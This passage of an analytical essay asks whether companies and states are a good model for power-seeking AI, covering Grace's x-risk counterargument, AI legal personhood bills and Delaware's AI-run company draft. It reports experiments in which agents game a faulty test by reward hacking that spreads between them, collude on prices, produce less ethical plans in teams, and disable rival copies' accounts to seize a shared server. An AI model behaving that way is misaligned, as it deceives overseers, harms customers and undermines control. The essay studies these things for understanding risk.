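*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a different problem: a small group of owners and officials would probably become extremely powerful while everyone else lost influence. People would still own the companies after wages disappeared, so they would receive the profits, and AI advisers could invest the money. According to the post, it is hard to see how those few people would lose control as well unless the AI systems were working against them. The post's guess is that their losing control without such misalignment is about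 a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Kulveit answered in the comments that formal power often comes to mean little. The British tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has little say in what it collects. Another reader objected that English kings didn't lose their power gradually, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The reader's history is right, which makes Britain a weak example of gradual change. But both sides accept that most people would lose their influence over organizations that no longer needed them, and the dispute is about who would control those organizations.

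The philosopher Petr Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that scenarios like this one leave out conflict. He complains that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, as though society would slide towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects the mere anticipation of advanced AI to cause major upheaval, possibly before the technology arrives. This is quite plausible. But people resist with strikes, votes and refusals, and automation would weaken some of these tools. Resistance would therefore work best early on, while organizations still needed the people who were resisting.

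The post *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the whole gradual disempowerment framework depends on how well institutions serve people now, because people have less to lose if institutions already serve them badly. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions are fairly well aligned with what people want, and note that even brutal systems have needed enough people alive and working to keep going. This dependence didn't protect the Jews of Józefów, because the German state didn't think it needed them.

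### Restraint without members

Human members restrain companies because executives fear prison and employees leak information and resign. An AI system with no human members lacks these restraints unless someone builds in a substitute, so the fairly good behaviour of most companies is little evidence of how such a system would behave. Yudkowsky warns against treating superintelligent machines as harmless merely because they have a precedent in corporations.

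The absence of human members who might refuse orders matters, however, only if a system or its owners already have some reason to gather power. A chess engine has no such members, and it doesn't seek power. Kapp did have a reason in 1920, and he might have lasted much longer than four days if machines had run Berlin's waterworks and ministries and obeyed whoever held the Chancellery.

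## What law grants organizations and how law and rivals limit them

Law determines who can act in an organization's name and what the organization owns. In 1920, for example, the German central bank refused to pay Wolfgang Kapp's side because he had no right to spend the state's money. These rules give companies and states some of their lasting power, while other rules limit what they can do with it.

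### What a company gets from the law

Legal personality means the law treats an organization as a single holder of rights and duties, which can own land, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Historians traditionally credit the idea to Pope Innocent IV, whose commentary of 1250 explained how a monastery could have rights although it had no soul (Hoel and Aguirre, *The Rights Monster*, 2026).

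A monastery owned its fields, so nobody inherited them when a monk died. Lawyers call this continuity perpetual succession. Suppose ten merchants form a traditional partnership, which ends when any partner dies or leaves, and each has a 3 per cent chance of doing so in a given year. The partnership has a 74 per cent chance (0.97¹⁰) of lasting a year and a 5 per cent chance of lasting ten. A company with the same ten owners would continue after any of them died or left.

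Shareholders also generally can't demand their money back. If 100 people each put £1,000 into a canal company, and one of them wants to leave when the canal is half dug, she can sell her shares to somebody else, and the company keeps her £1,000. If the company had to repay her, it might have to sell land and lock gates for a fraction of what they cost, and the other investors would hurry to get out before the money was gone. The legal scholar Margaret Blair argued in 2003 that this ability to lock in capital was a major reason why American businesses became corporations in the nineteenth century.

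Limited liability means that shareholders can lose only what they invested. This makes it much easier to raise money from strangers, but it also makes some harmful projects profitable for shareholders. Suppose a venture has a 90 per cent chance of earning £20 million and a 10 per cent chance of causing £300 million of damage. On average it loses money, since 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 300 = −£12 million. But if the company has only £50 million to lose, its owners can expect to gain 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 50 = £13 million. If the damage occurs, the victims bear the other £250 million.

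These rules do not require anyone to be ambitious, or even to agree. A company whose shareholders disagree about everything still owns its factories, which stay together under one name. The law creates a single owner without requiring a single mind, which supports the possibility claim. It gives weaker support to the tendency claim, because a village cricket club can have the same legal form without its members ever trying to expand it.

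### Runciman's artificial persons

In *The Handover* (2023), the historian David Runciman says he thinks modern states and corporations have more in common with smart machines than with ancient Rome. He starts from Thomas Hobbes, who in *Leviathan* (1651) called the state an "Artificiall Man" and compared it to a watch. Runciman thinks the state has agency because it can coordinate many people to do things on a scale no individual could manage, but he doesn't conclude that it is intelligent. Hobbes thought groups were often stupider than their members, and wanted a state that would work even with a fool in charge. The state is a person in an old sense of the word, related to the Latin for a mask, and people attribute actions to it whether or not it can think.

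Rome and the Catholic Church were also powerful and very long-lived. Runciman argues that the modern forms differ because people can copy them. He describes a "modern blueprint" that works in very different places, and reasons that Denmark and South Korea must have something in common if both are so prosperous.

In many countries, a founder can fill in a standard form and create a company, a new legal person, within days. Each new company copies the same legal blueprint. Copying is one requirement for selection, so the blueprint helps explain how a type of organization can spread without anyone planning it. But the law also limits companies, for example by requiring them to pay tax and publish accounts, and most are small businesses of the kind Hurst and Pugsley surveyed.

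The evidence about states is weaker. Two countries could be rich for many reasons besides a shared blueprint, and Runciman admits that copying is harder than it looks. South Sudan became independent in 2011 with a constitution, ministries and a seat at the United Nations, but it was in a civil war by the end of 2013.

### How law and competitors hold companies back

A charter once confined a company to a stated purpose, and courts could cancel anything it did beyond that. American states later competed for companies' registration fees by offering charters that allowed any lawful business. Company taxes and fees now bring in about a third of Delaware's revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware, so the state has a strong reason to keep its rules attractive to companies.

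Taxes slow a company's growth without stopping it. A company that earns 10 per cent a year and reinvests everything will be about 17 times as big after 30 years. If it pays a quarter of its profits in tax, it will still be about nine times as big. Bankruptcy stops only companies that can't pay their debts, so it won't stop a firm that profits from poisoning a river. Liability could make the poisoning unprofitable if somebody downstream can find out who did it, prove it and afford a lawyer.

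Antitrust law, which restricts monopolies, can break up even a very rich company. In 1911 the US Supreme Court ordered Standard Oil to be split into 34 companies. By then, rivals such as Gulf and Texaco, which had grown up on new oilfields, had already reduced its share of American refining from around 90 per cent to about 65 per cent. Like the courts, these competitors took years to weaken Standard Oil, and customers paid its prices in the meantime.

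Voters can elect a government that will regulate a company, even though they can't dismiss its directors. Large companies lobby the same government, and so can change the limits on their own power.

### The East India Company

On the last day of 1600, Queen Elizabeth I gave a group of London merchants, the East India Company, the sole English right to trade east of the Cape of Good Hope for 15 years. At first investors paid for each voyage separately and divided the proceeds when the ships came home. From 1657 the company had a permanent stock, which made it easier to maintain forts and warehouses that no single voyage would have justified. In 1661 a new charter allowed it to make war on non-Christian rulers.

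The company soon tried, going to war in 1686 with the far stronger Mughal Empire. By 1690 it had to ask for pardon and pay an indemnity. No later limit on the company worked so quickly or with so few deaths. But this limit depended on the empire's strength, and Mughal power crumbled after the emperor Aurangzeb died in 1707. Company troops defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey in 1757, with help from local bankers and a disloyal general. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces, home to some 20 million people.

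The rains failed in Bengal in 1769, and the East India Company went on collecting most of the land tax through the famine that followed. Officials at the time believed a third of Bengal's people had died, though some historians think the number was much lower. Parliament stepped in because the company ran short of cash in 1772 and asked for a loan, not because of the famine. The government lent it £1.4 million and imposed some supervision through the Regulating Act of 1773. Bankruptcy would have closed an ordinary firm, but the British state relied on the company's payments and many members of Parliament owned its shares.

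Parliament set up a board to oversee the company's political decisions in 1784. Legal liability did very little to limit the company. The House of Lords tried Warren Hastings, the former governor-general, for corruption and cruelty, and acquitted him in 1795 after seven years. Merchants who wanted a share of the trade limited the company more, by helping to persuade Parliament to end most of its Indian monopoly in 1813. Parliament ended the company's trading altogether in 1833.

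These measures limited the company's business much more than its rule. It had about 200,000 soldiers at the start of the nineteenth century, more than the British army, and it went on annexing territory until 1856. The next year many of its Indian soldiers rebelled. The war killed a great many people, mostly Indians, and in 1858 Parliament transferred the government of India to the Crown. The company survived as a legal person until 1874. Its shareholders drew a dividend of 10.5 per cent out of Indian taxes, then received £200 for every £100 of stock.

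The authority that had granted the charter could end the company's power, but it did so 93 years after the company was granted Bengal's taxes, and only after a famine and a war. The British state, a larger organization, then took over the company's army, officials and revenue, so the people the company had ruled were still not free.

### States, which no court can close

If a company loses a lawsuit and won't pay, officials can seize its property. No higher authority can reliably do the same to a state. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours, and that it owed compensation. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply, and never paid. States often do obey such rulings. Nigeria, for example,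 handed the Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon after losing a case in 2002, though nobody could have forced it to.

Bankruptcy doesn't close states either. Argentina has defaulted on its debts nine times.

The limits on a state therefore come from inside it or from other states. Elections and constitutions restrain a state only while enough soldiers and officials respect them, as enough did in Seoul in 2024. China's rulers faced no competitive election or independent court when they launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958, and their policies led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

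Other states are the most important outside limit on a state's power and also one of the main reasons it accumulates more. They can reverse a conquest, as a coalition did when it drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. But rivals also give each other a reason to tax and arm, as Tilly argued of European rulers. Companies rarely have to arm against their rivals, because the police protect them from each other.

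### Grace's argument that the case proves too much

If companies seek power and people live with them fairly well, the comparison may actually count against the fear of AI. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, develops this objection. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, such as human extinction.) She first sets out the standard case:

1. AI systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human will probably pursue goals, because systems that do so are useful.
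2. Their goals will probably be disastrous for people. Good goals are hard to specify and hard to instil, and most goals give a system a reason to control everything.
3. Such systems could take control of the future, either suddenly or by gradually gathering power and resources.

Grace then substitutes corporations for AI systems. Corporations also pursue goals, and their staff can together do things no individual can. Nobody knows how to write human values into a company, and one that only maximizes revenue may be useful for a while and then do great harm. By the same reasoning, corporations would very likely ruin the future. Grace accepts that they cause real problems, but says people don't generally think of these as existential.

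Grace argues that if the people inside corporations rein them in, or if corporations aren't clever or coherent enough to take over, then the argument about AI must mention these things and show that AI systems are different. She considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but can't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

Grace's demand for the missing premise is fair, and it applies equally to people who cite organizations in support of the fear. If they use the East India Company to show that power-seeking needs no single mind, they should also account for the fact that the company no longer exists. Another of Grace's points suggests what the premise might be. She says that whether seizing power helps with a goal depends on how difficult and risky it is, and imagines AI systems that try to increase Amazon's market share within the law. In her example, people might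 buy far too much, but killing everyone would never be the best way to sell things. Courts, police and competitors make seizing power harder and riskier, and would do so for an AI system too unless it could evade or overpower them.

Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein answered Grace that corporations have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. A corporation contains a small fraction of the world's people, who only partly share its aims and spend much of their effort coordinating with each other. By contrast, Jenner and Treutlein expect developers to keep building more capable AI systems until some can overpower everyone, so their argument doesn't depend on a system only slightly more capable than a person.

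One premise that separates AI from companies is that even the largest company employs a small share of humanity. Walmart, the largest private employer, has about 2.1 million staff, or roughly one person in 4,000 worldwide. But small numbers are less of a safeguard than they seem. The East India Company governed a population hundreds of times larger than its army, which it recruited mainly from the people it ruled. It was limited instead by its lack of independence from London.

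Their premise is also a forecast about AI, which the history of companies can't confirm. The forecast could be wrong if everyone else became more capable too. A soldier with a machine gun could have defeated a unit of Roman legionaries, but no soldier can conquer a modern country alone, because the other side also has machine guns. Whether AI systems would similarly restrain each other depends partly on whether they would collude.

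Another reply to Grace is that she chose the wrong organizations. The American and Chinese governments are much more powerful than any company, so they are the first place to look for the dangers of powerful systems. Governments have built thousands of nuclear weapons and have come close to using them, as in the Cuban Missile Crisis. They also forbid companies to own such weapons, so companies' fairly good record may be partly due to government power. If people on a planet with no organization larger than a family asked whether to form bigger ones, telling them only about companies would mislead them.

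The record of governments makes it much harder to call the restated argument's conclusion absurd. Governments are good evidence that powerful organizations can cause a catastrophe, but weaker evidence that one of them would end up in charge of the world. No government has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever. A nuclear war would also most likely come from rivalry between states, while Grace's third step is about systems that take control.

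### The legal status of AI systems

AI systems currently have no legal personality. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where an AI agent called Luna decides what to stock, sets prices and hires staff. But Luna can't own the stock, employ the staff in its own name or answer a lawsuit, so the business behind the shop has to.

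Most of the limits on companies can therefore apply to an AI system only through the people and companies that own or use it. A court can order an owner to pay damages or switch the system off, and tax, bankruptcy and antitrust law also apply to the owner. These limits work only if the authorities can identify the owner and the owner can still control the system. Rivals are the exception, since a competing company or a security team can obstruct the system without a court.

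Several American states have passed laws denying legal personhood to AI systems. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Utah's law forbids government bodies to grant or recognize legal personhood for AI, according to AGORA's summary, *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024). JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Tennessee's legislature had passed a similar bill, and a bill in Oklahoma had passed the House and a Senate committee. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts broadly similar bills in twelve states since 2022.

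Some of these bills also declare that AI systems aren't conscious. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* objects that legislators can't settle a scientific question, and The Regulatory Review calls such laws premature. The rules about property and management matter more for the question of power. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would prevent an AI system from owning anything or serving as a company's officer, director or manager, and would make its owner or user responsible for any harm it caused. The bill was still in committee in spring 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page. A Kentucky state representative has proposed a law that would stop people from using AI as a shield from criminal liability, according to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

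Delaware is considering nearly the opposite. The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), managed by an AI agent. An AIC would be a legal person distinct from its single owner, with perpetual duration, and could pursue any lawful purpose except banking. The owner would generally not be liable for its debts. An AIC would therefore have nearly everything the law gives an ordinary company. As of 19 November 2026, nobody had introduced the bill in the legislature.

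*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) is by the state's Secretary of State and the head of the company leading the project with industry. They argue that AI agents will trade with or without a legal identity, and that having one would give injured people somebody to sue. They warn that the business would move offshore without it, beyond the reach of any court.

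The draft limits AICs in several ways. A committee would have to admit each AIC to a trial that ends after 30 months, and applicants would have to swear that they could shut the agent down. The owner could dissolve the AIC at any time, and it would dissolve automatically if it had no owner. As under older corporate charters, a court could close an AIC that acted outside its stated purpose. But the owner could amend that purpose at any time, so this limit would restrain the agent more than the owner. An AIC couldn't own another AIC, though the draft doesn't clearly prevent it from owning an ordinary corporation that owns one. The committee could refuse to admit such a chain.

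The amount of money the owners have at risk matters most. In the example of the venture that might cause £300 million of damage, the owners wanted to go ahead because they stood to lose only £50 million. They would change their minds if the company had to hold more than £180 million, because a 10% chance of losing £180 million cancels out the £18 million they expect to gain. The draft lets the Secretary of State set the minimum capital for an AIC, and the Secretary's office would also collect fees from new AICs. Another clause requires the owner to keep adding money so that the AIC's assets exceed its liabilities, and lets creditors enforce this. Read literally, that clause could make the owner pay for the whole disaster, and it is unclear how this fits with the promise of limited liability.

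Critics object most to the liability shield. The chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee demanded documents about the plan in October, and the law professor Andrew Baker called the shield too generous, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). The bill's main drafter told Spotlight Delaware that the shield is companies' incentive to take part. Hoel and Aguirre object to companies run only by machines because they think almost any rights for AI would lead to more until people lost power. They want the law to require human control of every AI system.

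If both bills passed, Ohio would treat the appointment of an AI manager as void, while Delaware would require one. American states usually let a company's home state govern its internal affairs, so Ohio might not be able to keep a Delaware AIC out. Neither bill would do much about a system that ignores the law. TechSpot mentions recent incidents in which AI agents hacked other companies, and an agent can use someone else's computers without having the right to own property.

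## What changes when the parts are AI systems

Delaware's draft bill would put an AI agent in charge of a company. If AI agents also did all the company's work, it would have no human members to refuse orders, and its parts would differ from people in other ways. According to Yudkowsky's Arbital essay, an advanced AI could think much faster than a company, run exact copies of itself, pass information between its parts more easily, and improve the programs those parts run on.

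Some of these abilities would make an AI system more unified than a company. The standard argument for instrumental convergence would then apply to it directly, without needing companies as evidence. Other abilities would make the system better at gaining power but leave it as divided as before. Companies would then still be a fair model of its divisions, but it could do more than their record suggests.

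### Thinking speed

A company can do more work by hiring more people, but it can't make decisions faster than those people can think. Suppose ten department heads need five rounds of comments to agree on a plan, and each round takes a day. They would still need five days if the company hired another thousand employees. Ten AI agents that each reply within ten seconds could finish the same five rounds in under a minute.

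Companies are easier to control because they are slow. If a court needs 30 days to issue an order, a board that meets weekly can change its plans about four times before the order arrives. An AI system that revises its plans every minute can do so 43,200 times. This speed matters most for activities that happen inside computers, such as trading or hacking, because most of those revisions would be useless if each step had to wait for a physical delivery.

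Speed would help a system of AI agents gain power, but it wouldn't make the system more unified, since agents can also get in each other's way quickly. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. They had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that requested a place in the queue 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the shared system accepted 117 jobs.

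### Exact copies

A company that wants another engineer like its best one has to find someone similar, and the new engineer will have her own opinions and career plans. But a developer can run the same AI model a thousand times. Yudkowsky thinks an advanced AI could add perfectly cooperative copies of itself whenever it got more computing power.

If a thousand copies of an AI system all pursued one goal and shared what they learned, they would amount to a single agent running on a thousand computers. The argument that a divided system can gather power would then be unnecessary, and organizations would be a poor model for the copies because organizations can't copy their staff.

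Copies of current models act very much alike. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on a shared programming project, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In a pricing game, three to eight agents sold the same product, each for its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. This is some evidence against Cowen's expectation that AI systems will be as bad at colluding as people, although it comes from a simple game.

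Copies of a model can act alike without having the same goal. Anthropic gave three copies of a model access to one server and told each to rewrite the same program in a different language. None knew about the others at first. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began disabling each other's accounts and running scripts that kept shutting down each other's programs. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of 120 runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled.

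Copies of a model share its abilities, but each takes its immediate goal from its instructions. If one copy has instructions to write a program in Rust and another has instructions to write it in Go, the two are rivals. Copying can make a system far more unified than a company, but conflicting tasks can undo this.

The fight over the server is also the closest thing to power-seeking in these experiments. Nobody told the agents to take control of the machine. They did it because they couldn't finish the job while others kept undoing their work. Omohundro's chess robot would reason the same way about its off switch. But the experimenters had given the agents conflicting orders, and control of a server for four hours is not much power. Some agents gave up and refused to escalate.

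### Communication between the parts

In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of tens of thousands of people, who voted on their moves over the internet. Yudkowsky uses the game to show that a group gains little on tasks it can't divide up. A company playing Go in 2010 would have played about as well as the best player it could find. But Boeing can design a better aircraft than any single engineer because its engineers can work on different parts. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design.

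An AI system might be able to enlarge a single mind instead of adding more minds that have to talk to each other. This would make it better at strategy and also more unified, because all its parts would have the same information. If the US government had worked this way during the Cuban missile crisis, the Air Force would have known whatever the civilian experts knew about moving the missiles.

Today's agents mostly send each other messages, as office workers do, and they lose information in similar ways. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as two investments. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also knew something that pointed to the better one. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly, while groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85 per cent of the time and groups of the other models only 17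 to 36 per cent.

The benefits of teamwork are uneven too. Anthropic had 45 agents search for security flaws in 15 software projects while sharing a forum, and they found 266. Agents working separately found 21, using about a quarter as much computation. But roughly half of the team's discoveries were in places the separate agents did not search. Where both searched, the two methods used about the same amount of computation per flaw.

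Agents can share information in one way that people can't. A developer can copy an agent together with everything in its working memory, so the copy doesn't need the briefing that a new human assistant would. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) also predicts that developers will stop relying on elaborate prompts to make agents cooperate. If developers instead train agents as a team and reward the team's results, the agents will probably become more unified as well as more effective.

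### Improving the parts

Companies can train their employees but can't redesign their brains, whereas an AI system could help rewrite the program that all its parts run. Yudkowsky notes that very few companies even use internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time, perhaps because the results embarrass managers.

If each of ten revisions made every copy 10 per cent more productive, the same number of copies would do about 2.6 times as much work. A company, by contrast, has to teach improvements to its employees one by one, and loses some of that knowledge when people leave. Later revisions might produce smaller gains, since developers probably make the easiest improvements first. But if the gains stayed this large, Yudkowsky thinks a project two months ahead of its rivals could greatly extend its lead.

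The ability to revise themselves would mainly make AI systems more powerful, and its effect on their unity would depend on the purpose of the revisions. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, AI agents worked on training meant to make models behave as their developers intend. Anthropic calls the results early positive signals, but warns that its tests only approximate real misbehaviour and that it did not check whether the gains would survive extensive further training. Work of this kind could make every copy of a model behave more as its developer intends. If Omohundro is right that self-improving systems would remove their own inconsistencies, they could also become more unified around goals that no developer chose.

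### Whether a single model is consistent

A company is inconsistent partly because it contains many people, but a single AI model can also give different answers to the same question. Sohl-Dickstein, who ran the 2023 survey of opinions about coherence, later helped to measure this directly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, usually gave a model each task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

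error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by total error. Incoherence is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

Imagine a job that needs 100 hours of computing time. Three AI systems each request time for it on four occasions:

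| System | Hours requested | Average | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110, 110, 110, 110 | 110 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 90, 110, 90, 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| C | 90, 130, 90, 130 | 110 | 100 | 400 | 0.8 |

System C has an incoherence of 400/500 = 0.8, so most of its error is scatter. But it asks for 10 hours too many on average, as A does. Over 1,000 jobs, each would collect about 10,000 hours more than it needed. Critics of the paper similarly objected that a large share of variance is compatible with a consistent bias towards something harmful.

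The measure also doesn't test for coherence in the sense of having one consistent ranking of outcomes. Omohundro's driver might make the same circular trip every day, with no variance, though no consistent ranking could explain the route. Because the measure covers only errors, it also doesn't show how consistently a model pursues a goal when it succeeds.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the Chinese model Qwen3 on tasks including science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about safety. These were 2025 models, and developers have since released much more capable ones. In every setting, errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was not simply because harder problems take longer. When the researchers compared attempts at the same problem, the longer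 attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were still more incoherent.

On easy questions, errors were more consistent in larger Qwen3 models than in smaller ones, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed the same or rose with size. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got bigger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they learned the correct goal before they learned to pursue it reliably.

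Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. In their summary, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry. They worry, however, that if developers trained a system towards a badly chosen goal, bias would come to dominate as models improved.

A committee of copies could be much more consistent than any of its members, because averaging independent answers divides the variance by their number. Averaging doesn't change the bias, however. If system C averaged four requests for each job, its variance would fall from 400 to 100 and its incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. With 16 requests, its incoherence would fall to 0.2, but it would still ask for 10 hours too many on average. Hägele and colleagues confirmed with o4-mini that averaging reduces variance,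 but they point out that it is often impractical when actions can't be undone.

### Teams that behave worse than their members

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a group of agents can lack safety properties that its members have, and can have dangerous abilities that none of them has. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) looks for such differences between a group and its members in 12 business tasks.

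In ten of the tasks, a client asked a consultancy for a plan to reach a goal that a real company had pursued in ways that got it into trouble with regulators. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, which Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks involved programming. In one, the agents had to recommend news articles from a collection in which false stories tended to get more views. In the other, they had to decide which patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

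With Claude Opus 4.1, teams of agents did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. For the consultancy tasks, the ethics score measured how well a plan fitted the published principles Anthropic uses to train Claude. Single agents refused more often, but about 78 per cent of the ethics gap remained after Shen and colleagues removed the refusals. People who rated 74 of the plans also found the teams' plans less ethical, giving them an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents' plans.

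The main reason seems to be the division of labour. An agent that prepared only the financial projections tended not to consider who might get hurt. Some agents with broader roles objected and refused, but too few did so to have much effect. Their colleagues ignored their e-mails and then stopped writing to them.

The gap depends on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy tasks and almost disappeared in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap. So teams of AI agents sometimes behave worse than their members. Shen and colleagues measured how hard the teams pursued a client's goal, which is different from gathering money or computing power for themselves.

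### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how one agent's cheating affects others, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tricks for passing the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer that the test expected.

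Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, they could read a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, when this record was empty, 33 per cent cheated. Vaid traced most of this to one sentence in the instructions, which explained that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. After seeing an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

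Rejecting the cheats only partly solved the problem. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents helped much more when they came before the system had accepted a cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for other agents. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

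These experiments show group behaviour that nobody planned. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, but nobody told the other agents to follow it, and their instructions forbade cheating. The experiments do not show the agents accumulating power. The cheating agents gained no money, authority or computing time, and a network full of cheats is no harder to switch off than an honest one.

The process resembles Alchian's account of firms that imitate successful rivals. If a system accepted work from agents that had taken more computing time than they needed, that habit might spread in the same way, but Vaid didn't test this.

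### Selection among AI systems

Imitation is one ingredient of selection. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems will also have the others, variation and differences in how fast they spread. He expects selfish systems to spread best, and he calls a system selfish if its behavior spreads its own information, often at others' expense, whatever it intends. A cuckoo that lays its eggs in another bird's nest is selfish in this sense.

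Hendrycks imagines that some companies tell their agents never to break the law, and others tell theirs only not to get caught. The looser rule gives agents more options, so they will sometimes earn more, and other companies will copy the rule. Suppose 1 per cent of agents start with the looser rule, and the ratio of these agents to the rest rises by 5 per cent with each generation. They will make up half of all agents after about 94 generations. That would take 94 years if a generation lasted a year, but less than two years if it lasted a week. Companies usually copy each other's habits slowly and badly, whereas developers can copy software exactly, so selection could be much stronger among AI systems than among companies.

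Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks that selection is pushing AI systems in a different direction. He argues in *The Resource Frame* (2026), a revised version of an essay from 2025, that training adjusts a model until it performs its tasks better, without scoring it on its own survival. A failed version of a model still provides information for the next adjustment, whereas an animal that dies young passes on nothing. Developers can also start a model for one job and stop it afterwards. Like Boudry, Drexler compares this to breeding domestic animals.

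Drexler accepts Bostrom's thesis for systems that pursue final goals, and he grants that models can learn human ambitions from text. He worries more about systems that give people what they seem to want and harm them in the process, as social media can.

He is persuasive about training, but much of Hendrycks's argument concerns what happens afterwards, when companies decide which agents to buy, copy and trust with their bank accounts. Most customers would rather have an agent that does its job than one that hoards their computing time. But they can judge agents only by what they see, and Hendrycks points out that merely appearing useful also helps a product spread. In Vaid's experiments, people had designed the automatic check that accepted the cheats.

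In *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich argue that even a ruthless market may not favour selfish traits when people plan the selection. They agree, however, that AI systems could be a grave danger if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. Much of the disagreement is therefore about who decides which systems get copied. If a person has to approve every copy, selection favours whatever satisfies that person. But if agents could earn money, rent servers and install copies of themselves, selection would favour whatever kept the copies running, which would probably include gathering resources.

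Drexler says his opponents must show that every sufficiently capable AI would become dangerously independent, while he need only show that some designs would stay under control. This asks too much of his opponents. Someone who thinks AI systems would *usually* seek power can accept that safe designs exist, and those designs will help only if developers choose them.

Drexler favours a design modelled on human organizations. Some AI systems would draw up plans, people would choose one, and other systems would carry out limited tasks and monitor the results. He therefore cites organizations as evidence that people can steer a powerful system with no single mind, which is almost the opposite of how they are usually used in this debate. Shen and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because dividing up the work was part of why their agents overlooked its harms. Their teams had no people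 choosing between plans, but a person in that position would still have to notice problems the agents had left out.
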